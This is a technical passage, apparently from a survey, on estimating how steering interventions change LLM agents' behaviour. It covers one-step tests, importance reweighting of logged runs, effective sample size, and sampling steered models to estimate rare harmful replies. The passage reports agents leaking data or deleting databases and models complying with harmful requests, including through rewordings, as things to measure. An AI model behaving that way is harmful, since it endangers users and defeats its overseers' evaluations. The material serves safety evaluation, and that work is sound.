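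The measured damage also depends on the denominator. The 52 broken decisions are 20% of the 264 that were correct before steering, but 56% of the 93 correct decisions that steering touched. The first figure is the loss over this mix of questions, and the second is the risk to a correct decision once steering is triggered. Even with the classifier's confidence threshold raised to 0.9, more than half of the correct decisions that steering touched became wrong.

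Random controls changed the conclusion for some models. In Phi-3.5-mini, a random vector of the same length produced a net gain of only 14, which supports the claim that the chosen direction matters. In Mistral-7B, the chosen direction gained 12 decisions, the reversed direction 19, and random directions 29 on average. An evaluator who saw only the gain of 12 would have attributed it to the chosen direction, even though random vectors also produce gains.

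An ordinary agent log has no such labels, so someone has to judge at least a sample of the steps. The labels also give every mistake equal weight, even though an unnecessary deletion may ruin the run while an unnecessary question uses up one turn. Weighting mistakes by their consequences requires estimating each action's advantage, which is how much it raises or lowers the expected outcome.

### Predicting success and side effects

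Some researchers try to predict the effects of steering without running a steered forward pass. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to activations from earlier layers. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct next token at the best layer. Across 24 families of simple factual prompts, this share's rank correlation with the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

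Billa built these families to share the same format, each with two possible one-token answers. Across five more varied tasks, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was only 0.18 and could have been due to chance. Agent logs are also varied, and an action such as a tool call takes many tokens, so the method may not work on them.

Side effects are harder to forecast. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviors changed 67 behaviors in three models, using a language model as the judge. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, so it cannot capture side effects that depend on which of the two behaviors is steered. In Gemma-3-4B,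 for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only unsteered text. They fit a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers after the steering layer, and a probe rⱼ that recognizes behavior j in those later activations. For a steering vector v, the predicted side effect is

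(Wv) · rⱼ

Among the strongest tenth of predictions, the forecast predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction was correct in 50% to 58%. The forecast was worse at predicting size. How strongly each behavior responds to steering in general was a better predictor of where the largest effects would occur. The forecast can therefore help an evaluator decide which behaviors to test, but it cannot show that a side effect is small enough to ignore.

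Letting the steered model write a few tokens gives a more direct signal. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated the first few tokens with steering and then ran the unsteered model over the same text. A classifier used the differences in activations to predict whether steering would have too little effect, succeed, or make the full reply incoherent. They trained and tested it on 1.4 million replies from three small models.

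For vectors made by subtracting average activations, the classifier's macro-F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights each outcome equally and has a maximum of 1) was about 0.8 on concepts from training and 0.72 on new ones. The classifier identified 87% to 93% of the incoherent replies but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as having too little effect. Using it to search for a dose that works achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every dose, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

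An evaluator could run this check on logged agent histories to rule out doses that quickly destroy the text. But Fan and colleagues used 50 single-turn prompts, and the other two predictors also come from single completions or replies. None of the three has been tested against whole agent rollouts.

### How a correct one-step result can mislead

Suppose an agent works for 50 steps and has a 0.2% chance of breaking a rule at each one. Steering halves this to 0.1% at every logged state, and the evaluator measures both rates perfectly. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a run should fall from

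1 − 0.998⁵⁰ = 9.5%

to

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

Now suppose that 20% of the steered runs enter a situation after step 20 that appears nowhere in the log, and that the rate there is 1% per step for the remaining 30 steps. The violation rate in those runs is

1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.99³⁰ = 27.5%

and the rate over all steered runs is

0.8 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 27.5% = 9.4%

Almost all of the benefit has disappeared, although every number measured from the log was correct. A larger log from the original agent would not help, because the original agent never reaches the new situation. If only 5% of steered runs reached it, the overall rate would be 6.0%. If slightly more than 20% reached it, steering would make the agent less safe.

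If one unusual action leads to the new situation, forward passes will show that action's probability rising at step 20, so the evaluator has a warning and can investigate what follows. But if the new situation builds up gradually, for example as extra search results fill the agent's context, the change may not stand out at any single step.

### Where the test remains useful

The test can show that an intervention does almost nothing. Imagine running the original and intervened agents side by side, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. The two runs stay identical until the agents first choose differently. The chance that this ever happens is at most the sum, over all steps, of the average total variation distance at the original agent's histories. For any outcome between 0 and 1, such as the violation rate, this sum also limits the closed-loop effect:

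|Δ| ≤ Σₜ E[TVₜ]

where TVₜ is the total variation distance at step t. The log supplies these averages, apart from sampling error. If the average distance is 0.0001 over 50 steps, the violation rate can change by at most half a percentage point. If it is 0.01, the limit is 50 points, which is useless. The bound can therefore clear only very weak interventions. A researcher who merely wants to drop unpromising candidates can use a looser rule, such as discarding any vector that changes the relevant probabilities no more than random vectors do.

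The test can also locate the steps where an intervention is most likely to change the agent's choice. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered six models to make fewer unnecessary tool calls. From a forward pass over the prompt, they took the average level of sparse autoencoder features associated with calling a tool and subtracted the average level of those associated with asking the user for information to get a margin. On questions that required a tool, five of the models kept 95.7% of their calls, and 97.3% of the lost calls were in the half with the lower margins.

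This worked where Li and Li's confidence threshold failed, probably because the margin measures how close the model is to changing its decision, while their classifier's confidence measures how sure the classifier is about the kind of mistake the model is making. The sixth model, Gemma-3-1B, lost 24% of its calls even under a weaker intervention. Shi and colleagues tested only single-turn decisions, but an evaluator could rank the steps of a logged run the same way and replay only those near the boundary.

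The third use of the test is to detect collateral damage. The evaluator runs it on steps where the original agent acted correctly and on tasks unrelated to the intervention's purpose. Billa similarly measured the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. Damage at logged states is good evidence against an intervention, because the intervened agent can reach many of those states too.

A test that finds no damage is weaker evidence, especially when the intervention touched few correct decisions. In Qwen3-8B, Li and Li's method broke none of the six correct decisions it touched, so the true rate of damage could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 such decisions with none broken, and the result would apply only to the kinds of situations already in the log.

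## Reweighting logged trajectories

Forward passes over a log give the probability of every recorded action with and without the intervention. Reweighting, also called importance sampling, multiplies these probabilities along each run to estimate the closed-loop effect. It weights each run by how much more or less often the agent would produce it under the intervention. The method needs no model of the environment and gives the right answer with enough data, but long agent runs often require more data than is feasible to collect.

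### The estimator

The evaluator wants the average outcome of the intervened agent, which is a sum over all possible runs:

E′[Y] = Σ p′(τ) Y(τ)

Multiplying and dividing each term by p(τ), the run's probability under the original agent, gives

E′[Y] = Σ p(τ) × w(τ) × Y(τ), where w(τ) = p′(τ) / p(τ)

This is an average over the original agent's runs, and the log is a sample of those runs. With N logged runs, the estimate is therefore

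V = (1/N) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) Y(τᵢ)

Tong, Li and Sheng (2026), in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*, write out the weight in full. For a run of two steps it is

w = [p(o₁) π′(a₁ | h₁) p(o₂ | h₁, a₁) π′(a₂ | h₂)] / [p(o₁) π(a₁ | h₁) p(o₂ | h₁, a₁) π(a₂ | h₂)]

Both agents face the same environment, so p(o₁) and p(o₂ | h₁, a₁) appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only the ratios of action probabilities. The environment can include people whose behavior nobody could write as a formula, as long as they respond the same way to the same actions. If a website has changed since the trajectories were logged, the estimate applies to the intervened agent on the old website.

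The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many logs equals the true value. This requires the original agent to have some chance of producing every run that the intervened agent could produce, a condition called overlap.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the invoice example, where each leak has a weight of 30, estimates from logs of 1,000 runs average to the correct leak rate, 0.06. But the standard error is 0.042, and about 14% of such logs contain no leaks and give an estimate of zero. With 1,000 fresh runs of the intervened agent, the standard error would be 0.0075. About 31 fresh runs would estimate the leak rate as precisely as the 1,000 logged runs do.

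### Per-decision, self-normalized and clipped weights

If the outcome is a sum of costs rₜ that arise during the run, such as the money spent at each step, the evaluator can weight each cost by the ratios up to that step only:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ρ₁:ₜ rₜ

where ρ₁:ₜ is the product of the first t ratios. This per-decision version is also unbiased. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, prove that the shorter product has a lower variance than the full one whenever the two policies differ later in the run. Their subject is the gradients used in training, but the same argument applies to costs. Whatever has happened so far, the later ratios multiply to one on average, so they add noise to an earlier cost without correcting anything. The shorter product does not help with an outcome that is known only at the end, such as whether the agent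 completed its task.

The self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

V = Σᵢ wᵢ Yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The self-normalized estimate has a bias that shrinks as the log grows, and its variance is usually much lower. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates with and without self-normalizing in two simulators of sepsis treatment, where the true value is known. Self-normalizing reduced the root-mean-square error from 2.14 to 0.29 in one simulator and from 0.41 to 0.053 in the other. The self-normalized estimate always stays within the range of the logged outcomes, which makes failures harder to notice. If one run carries nearly all the weight, for example, the estimate is close to that run's outcome.

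Clipping replaces each weight with min(w, c). *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) set c to 5 when training a language model on text from slightly older versions of itself. The cap limits the variance but introduces a bias that more data does not remove. In the invoice example, a cap of 10 gives an expected leak rate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.014, so the usual 95% interval around 0.02 would exclude the true rate of 0.06. Clipping tends to understate new violations because it reduces the weights of runs that the intervention makes much more likely.

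| Version | Weight | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Product of all ratios | None, given overlap | Can grow exponentially with the length of the run |
| Per-decision | Product of the ratios up to each cost | None, given overlap | Lower for costs early in the run |
| Self-normalized | Full product divided by the average product | Shrinks as the log grows | Usually much lower than plain |
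| Clipped | Full product, capped at c | Remains however large the log is | Limited by the cap |

### What the log must contain

The weights are correct only if the evaluator knows the probability with which the original agent chose each token. The log should therefore store the exact tokens, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Ideally, it also stores each token's probability when it was sampled.

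The temperature changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and an intervention raises the probability of one from 0.1 to 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 2. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.012 and 0.059, and the ratio is 4.8. An evaluator who ignored the temperature would get the weight wrong by a factor of 2.4 on this token alone. Ignoring a scaffold rule that changes what the model can write, such as one that discards malformed tool calls and samples again, can also make the weight wrong.

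Logs that omit the agent's reasoning have a more serious gap, because the agent's next action depends on the reasoning it has just written, even if the user never sees it. Without that text, the evaluator would have to add up the action's probability over every chain of reasoning the model could have written. A summary can't replace the text, because the model did not condition on the summary.

The inference software matters because two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from the same model. This problem is familiar in reinforcement learning of language models, where researchers often generate text with one program and train with another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the mismatch to numerical precision, hardware, low-level code and differences between implementations. Piché and colleagues also cite quantization, which stores a model's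 weights at lower precision, as a cause. According to Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because differences in routing compound from layer to layer.

Small errors in recomputed log-probabilities add up over a long run. If each one has an independent error of 0.01, the total error over 20,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1.4, enough to change a typical weight by a factor of four. An evaluator can check for this by computing the weights with the intervention switched off, when they should all equal one. Huang and colleagues use a similar baseline, because software differences can spread out the weights even when the same version of a model generates the text and is trained on it.

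A log may contain runs from several versions of the agent. If a share αⱼ of the runs comes from version j, the evaluator can divide by the average probability, Σⱼ αⱼ pⱼ(τ), instead of the probability under the version that produced the run. Tong and colleagues cite a theorem showing that this weighting is close to optimal. It also relaxes the overlap condition, because only one version needs a reasonable chance of producing a given run. However, it requires a forward pass over every run for every version.

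### How greedy and top-p sampling destroy overlap

If both agents decode greedily, a logged run has a weight of one when the intervened agent would have made all the same choices, and zero otherwise. The runs in which the intervened agent does something new are missing from the log. Suppose 30% of the logged runs have a weight of zero, and 2% have a weight of one and break a rule. The intervened agent's violation rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 32%.

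Top-p sampling causes a milder form of the same problem. The model keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and never samples the rest. Here is an invented example with p = 0.95:

| Next action | Original model | Original agent after top-p | Intervened agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Ask the user | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
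| Delete the file | 0.04 | 0 | 0.30 |

The log contains no deletions, so it provides no evidence about what happens in the 30% of cases where the intervened agent deletes the file. The average weight is 0.70 instead of one, a sign that these cases are missing. Self-normalizing removes that sign, because dividing by the sum of the weights treats the missing runs as if they turned out like the others. After ten such steps, the log would cover only 2.8% of the intervened agent's behavior.

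Truncating the intervened agent's token distribution also discards data. A single logged token outside that agent's top-p set gives the whole run a weight of zero. If each token has a 0.0001 probability of falling outside the set, only about 14% of 20,000-token runs have a nonzero weight.

The simplest solution is to record some runs at a temperature of 1 without truncation. The agent will make more odd choices in those runs than it usually does in deployment, so a developer may only be willing to collect them in a test environment.

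Full sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, which guarantees overlap in theory, but the log may still lack runs that are common under the intervention. For example, Yap's original agent never ran code, while the autonomy-steered one often did. Reweighting the original agent's log cannot make up for the missing runs.

### How quickly a log loses its value

The usual measure of what remains after reweighting is the effective sample size:

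ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and approaches one when one run has nearly all the weight. Huang and colleagues explain that, if the weights are only weakly related to the quantity being averaged, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance for a single run divided by the effective sample size.

That condition can fail for safety outcomes. In the invoice example, 1,000 logged runs have an effective sample size of about 116, but for measuring leaks they are only as informative as 31 fresh runs. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the fact that leaks occur only in the most heavily weighted runs.

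To calculate how the effective sample size depends on the strength of the intervention and the length of the run, suppose the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal over the original agent's runs, with mean m and variance s².

1. The weights must average one. For a log-normal quantity this means exp(m + s²/2) = 1, so m = −s²/2.
2. The total KL divergence D over a run is the average of −log w, which is s²/2. Hence s² = 2D. (In this special case, D is the same in both directions.)
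3. The average squared weight is exp(2m + 2s²) = exp(s²) = exp(2D).
4. The effective share of the log is the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight, so

ESS / N ≈ exp(−2D)

D adds up over tokens, so the effective share shrinks exponentially with length:

| KL per token (nats) | Tokens per run | Total D (nats) | Effective share | What 10,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
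| 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 | 96% | 9,608 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 67% | 6,703 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Nothing usable |

An intervention that barely affects the evaluation of a chat reply can thus make an agent's log useless, because the intervened agent's runs hardly resemble the logged ones. A typical run of the intervened agent has a log weight of about D. When D is 2 nats, 2.3% of the logged runs have a weight that high, compared with about one in eight billion when D is 20 nats.

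The effective sample size computed from such a log will be a small number, but not 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, because the formula cannot give a value below one. It will be based on whichever runs happen to have the largest weights, none of which resemble the intervened agent's behavior.

To keep the effective share of the log above a tenth, D must stay below about 1.15 nats for the whole run, or about 0.00006 nats per token over 20,000 tokens. Poupart and colleagues steered their gridworld policy with a budget of 0.1 nats per decision. At that strength, the effective share would fall below a tenth by the twelfth decision.

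Per-decision weights help with early events. At 0.0001 nats per token, the variance of the weight is 1.7 at token 5,000 and 54 at token 20,000. An evaluator can therefore estimate costs incurred in the first quarter of a run much more precisely than the run's final outcome.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements support the assumption about growth. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool, in runs of up to five turns and 8,000 tokens. At three points in training, the standard deviation of the log weight grew roughly with the square root of the token's position, as expected if each token adds an independent amount. However, they compared successive versions of a model during training, and the result may not hold for steering, which may shift many tokens in a coordinated way.

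The normal approximation also overestimates the effective sample size when a few decisions account for most of the change. In the invoice example, D is 0.91 nats when averaged over the intervened agent's actions, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 162, compared with the true 116. Averaging over the logged actions instead would give 0.42 nats and an effective sample size of 431. The formula is useful for ruling out hopeless cases before collecting data, but once the weights are available, the evaluator should calculate the effective sample size from them.

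### Measured effective sample sizes

Medicine provides some of the clearest examples, because doctors cannot try an unproven treatment policy just to measure it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-4B to imitate doctors' treatment of sepsis. Every four hours, the model makes eight proposals for doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and a second model picks the most promising one. The paper evaluates this policy on records of 500 patients, with about ten decisions per patient.

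Even after each step's ratio was limited to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the ratios, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. A small network trained only to imitate the doctors still had an effective sample size of just 2.46. Its ratios hit the limits in only 0.19% of steps, so its low effective sample size came mostly from modest differences that multiplied over the run.

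Pei and colleagues still report a fairly narrow 95% interval for their policy's value, from 0.76 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their estimator combines the weights with a fitted value model, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting that model, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the weighted data are informative. For a policy that chose doses at random, the same method gave a value of −1.50, which is below the scale's minimum.

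The effective sample size can also collapse in short runs. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients with two decisions each and six possible treatments. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee attributes the collapse to rare treatments, such as one that 2.5% of the patients received. By the log-normal formula, a share of 0.21% corresponds to about 3.1 nats, which is nearly three times the limit for keeping a tenth of the log.

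Clinical records do not include the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment, so researchers have to estimate it. An estimate that is too close to zero produces a very large weight. Using a language model's exact probabilities removes this source of error, but not the variance caused by real differences between two policies.

The effective sample size also collapses in language-model training when the probabilities are available. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using text generated by versions of the model up to ten updates old. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence jumped and accuracy dropped sharply. The age of the text alone is a poor predictor of how far the effective sample size falls. In Piché and colleagues' system, some tokens came from older versions than in any of the conventional training runs, yet the effective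 sample size matched that of a conventional run with only eight updates per batch of text. The dose of a steering vector is probably a similarly poor predictor.

To avoid the collapse, many training methods weight each token by its own ratio and ignore the ratios of earlier tokens. This keeps the variance low but does not correct for the text the model has already written. Other methods take the geometric mean of all the ratios. Shen and colleagues show that this is biased too, because a short and a long reply with the same average log-ratio get the same weight, although their true weights differ.

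Ignoring the earlier ratios has a cost even in training. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods on four mathematics competitions:

| Method | Average score, Qwen3-4B | Average score, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's own ratio | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| Geometric mean over the reply | 47.7% | 55.5% |
| Product of the ratios up to each token | 51.4% | 58.8% |

They also had to clip the products. A fixed range from 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones, so they widened the range with the square root of the token's position. Shen and colleagues kept the weight of the whole reply but reduced it smoothly when it became extreme. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, their method scored 70.0%, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative in their main comparison.

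An evaluator cannot use these methods unchanged. Distorted weights are acceptable in training as long as the updates improve the model on average, but a safety evaluation requires an accurate estimate of the effect's size. Weighting each action only by its own ratio would also ignore how the intervention changes which situations the agent reaches.

### Remedies and their price

**Intervening at only a few steps.** Suppose an intervention adds 0.001 nats per token to D. If it is applied to all 20,000 tokens of a run, almost none of the log remains usable, but over 500 tokens D is only 0.5 nats and 37% of the log remains. The evaluator has to make sure that later tokens are unaffected, because a transformer reuses the stored activations of earlier ones. The result also applies only to intervening at those steps. That may be acceptable when a few steps matter most, as in Pinto's experiment,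 where steering up to the first tool result produced most of the effect.

The KL divergence D grows roughly with the square of the dose, so halving the dose can reduce D from 2 to 0.5 nats and raise the effective share from 1.8% to 37%. But the resulting estimate is for half the dose, and extrapolating to the full dose is risky because effects can reverse at higher doses, as they did with Yap's tool-use vector.

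Pei and colleagues used a related method at a second hospital. They mixed each new policy with an estimate of the doctors' own policy, and increased the new policy's share only as far as the weights remained well spread. This solved the overlap problem, but after mixing, the random policy and the doctors' policy both had an estimated value of 0.330. Mixing had probably removed much of the difference the evaluation was meant to measure.

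**Merging equivalent token sequences into one action.** An agent can often express the same action in several ways. Suppose it searches for either "Oslo weather" or "weather Oslo", and the search engine returns the same page:

| Action | Original agent | Intervened agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches "Oslo weather" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Searches "weather Oslo" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Asks the user | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

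Treating the two searches as different actions reduces the effective share of the log to 48% at this single step. If the evaluator first adds the probabilities of the two searches, both agents search with probability 0.80, all the ratios are one, and the effective share stays at 100%.

Xie and colleagues prove that merging removes exactly the variance caused by differences within each group. They tested this on recommendation lists whose order does not affect the outcome. For lists of eight items, merging all 40,320 orders reduced the plain estimator's error from 12.3 to 1.75. Their algorithm computes the total probability from the list's 256 subsets. This took 9 seconds in their test, compared with 27 hours for adding up every order.

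The algorithm assumes that the next choice depends on which items are already in the list but not on their order. Language models are usually sensitive to order, so Xie and colleagues present the chosen items in a fixed order, which changes the policy under evaluation. The same problem arises when an agent rereads its own search query, because two queries that return the same page may still lead to different later actions. Merging is safest when the scaffold converts each action into a standard form before the model reads it again.

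The evaluator must also be able to list the sequences. Pei and colleagues restricted their model to 25 short dose codes, so they could calculate every action's probability exactly, but free text has too many variants to list. Their effective sample size of 1.9 also shows that merging cannot help when the policies disagree about the actions themselves.

**Weighting situations instead of histories.** The evaluator can replace the product of all past ratios with a single ratio, which is how often the intervened agent reaches the current situation divided by how often the original agent does. Different histories that lead to the same situation then share one weight. This reduced the error of Xie and colleagues' self-normalized estimates from 0.29 to 0.057 in one of the two sepsis simulators and from 0.053 to 0.027 in the other.

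The same situations recur constantly in a simulator with a limited set of states, but a language-model agent reads its entire transcript, and two long transcripts are almost never identical. The evaluator would have to group transcripts into broader situations, such as "has opened the folder but has not sent the email". The method is exact only if each agent behaves the same way after every history in a group. Otherwise it reduces variance but adds a bias of unknown size.

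Learning the ratios from data does not reliably reduce error. Xie and colleagues tested two established methods of learning them in the same simulators. In one simulator, both had slightly smaller errors than ordinary self-normalized weights (0.26 compared with 0.29). In the other, their errors were more than ten times as large as those of the ordinary weights (0.76 and 0.72 compared with 0.053). One method also failed to converge in about a third of its trials.

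### When to reject an estimate

Rhee rejects reweighting if the effective sample size is below 10% of the log. At their second hospital, Pei and colleagues required at least 10% at every time point and allowed no patient to carry more than 10% of the weight. The share is a convention, since 1% of a million runs is still 10,000 runs, but a low share is a warning that the most important runs may be missing. An evaluator should reject a reweighted estimate in any of these cases:

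1. The log lacks the exact tokens, the hidden reasoning or the sampling settings.
2. The original agent used greedy decoding, or truncated sampling excluded actions that the intervened agent would take.
3. With the intervention switched off, the weights differ noticeably from one.
4. The average weight with the intervention on is further from one than chance would explain.
5. The effective sample size is below 10% of the log or too small for the precision required, or one run carries more than 10% of the weight.
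6. Only a handful of logged runs contain the violation in question, whatever the overall effective sample size.
7. The estimate changes substantially with the clipping threshold, or lies outside the possible range.
8. Forward passes show that the intervened agent would often take an action that the log contains rarely or never.

The last check catches failures that may not show up in the weights. Suppose the original agent deletes a database in one run out of 100,000 and the intervened agent does so in 5% of runs. A log of 1,000 runs from the original agent has a 99% chance of containing no deletion. In such a log, if the agents otherwise behave alike, every weight is 0.95, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, and the estimated deletion rate is zero.

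## Estimating rare behavior by sampling from a steered model

Reweighting is far more efficient when the evaluator can choose which agent produces the runs. In the invoice example, 1,000 runs of the original agent estimated the intervened agent's leak rate only as precisely as 31 fresh runs would have. If the evaluator instead runs the intervened agent 1,000 times to estimate the original agent's leak rate of 0.002, about 60 runs end in a leak. Each has a weight of 1/30, so the estimate is 60 × (1/30) / 1,000 = 0.002. Its standard error is 0.00025, which would take about 32,000 runs of the original agent to match.

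Steering helps because it makes leaks common. Runs without a leak add zero to the estimate whatever their weight, so only the leaking runs' weights affect it, and these weights are small and equal.

Researchers sample from a steered model to estimate how often the original model misbehaves when it does so too rarely to observe. This is the closest working example of reweighting between a steered model and its original, but it estimates the behavior of the original model rather than the steered one.

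### From single tokens to whole replies

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an early version from 2024. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the most probable next token when small models of one to four layers read random strings. The true frequencies ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about 65,000 forward passes.

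ARC compared two ways to estimate the probability that a model outputs a rare token. Importance sampling draws strings that are more likely to produce the token and then reweights them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary strings and estimates the probability from its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling. However, importance sampling needs an example of the behavior, while extrapolation can still work when nobody can find one.

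In these tests all the randomness was in the input and the behavior was a single token, so ARC called for work on longer outputs. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed query. They sample k replies from a steered version of the model and compute

Q = (1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

where p(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the steered one. The judge, another language model, sets h(x) to 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The weights are the inverse of those used to predict an intervention's effect.

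The ideal model to sample from would give only harmful replies, with the same relative frequencies as in the original model. Every weight would then equal the harm rate, so one sample would be enough, but building this model would require already knowing the harm rate. Steering approximates it by making harmful replies more common, but stronger steering also makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore use two techniques to bring the steered model closer to the original.

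**Mixing.** At each token, they sample from a blend of the two models:

q_mix = (1 − β)q + βp

If β is 0.1, no token's ratio p/q_mix can exceed 10. Without mixing, a token that steering nearly eliminates could have a ratio in the thousands, and one reply containing it could dominate the estimate. The limit is per token, so a 100-token reply's ratio can still reach 10¹⁰⁰, a limit too large to help by itself. In practice, mixing helps mostly by moving ordinary ratios closer to one.

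**Switching.** The steered model writes the first t tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, each token's probability is the same under the sampling procedure as under the original model, so its ratio is one and adds no variance. If steering adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token, the weight of a 200-token reply typically varies by a factor of about 90 under the log-normal approximation. Switching after 20 tokens reduces this to about four. The technique helps only if a steered opening is enough to make a harmful reply likely.

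Angell and colleagues choose the dose, β and t, by generating replies under many random settings. They weight the harmful replies to represent those of the original model, then pick the setting under which these replies are most probable. The same replies can be used to evaluate every setting, because scoring a new setting takes only a forward pass over the saved text. They choose the setting using 10% of the queries and apply it to all of them.

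### How well the estimates match brute force

Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to trick the models into answering. As a reference, they drew 10,000 replies per request from each original model at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
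|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Estimates from 1,000 steered replies agreed with the reference for most requests. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each trait. On these questions, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behavior was rarest.

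The reference probabilities are least reliable for the rarest behavior, where the method is most useful. At a probability of one in 10,000, the reference is based on about one harmful reply, and the 95% interval around a count of one is 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests whose reference was zero, which leaves only about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion also distorts the comparison, because a request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference is at least ten times too high.

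A second experiment gives the method some independent support. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive, and estimated the harm probability of every version. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. They then sampled 100 replies from the unsteered models to the rewordings with the highest estimates. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. The method therefore found real differences in risk, although 5 × 10⁻¹² is far too small to check by sampling.

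The rewordings also show why one precise estimate says little about deployment. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted this chance well for the other 70%. The prediction assumes that new queries come from the same distribution, and that assumption would fail if the users or tasks changed.

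Two other limits matter for agents. The method's accuracy depended heavily on the settings. The error varied with the steering dose, and the chosen setting had the lowest error in all five models. The paper also doesn't report how long the replies were, so its results don't show how quickly the method becomes less accurate as replies get longer.

### Extrapolating from the altered model to the original

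Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, avoids importance weights. It blends the logits (the scores a model gives each possible next token before they become probabilities) of the original model and a version that refuses less:

logits = λ × original + (1 − λ) × altered

The evaluator samples replies at several values of λ and records how often the replies at each value comply with a harmful request. Where the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as λ rises, so the evaluator can extend the line to λ = 1, the original model. For example, if compliance is 10% at λ = 0.5 and 1% at λ = 0.7, the line predicts about 0.03% at λ = 1.

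A partial explanation for the straight line is that the logarithm of any single text's probability changes linearly with λ, apart from the terms that make the probabilities at each token add up to one. But these terms, and the sum over many harmful texts, can bend the line.

The method's first test used harmful requests that Qwen3-4B refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation ranked the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies, and it beat importance sampling.

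This result is limited because the score depended only on the order of the estimates, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would have scored just as well. The importance sampling that did worse was also a simpler version, which drew replies directly from the altered model without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

### When the two models fail in different ways

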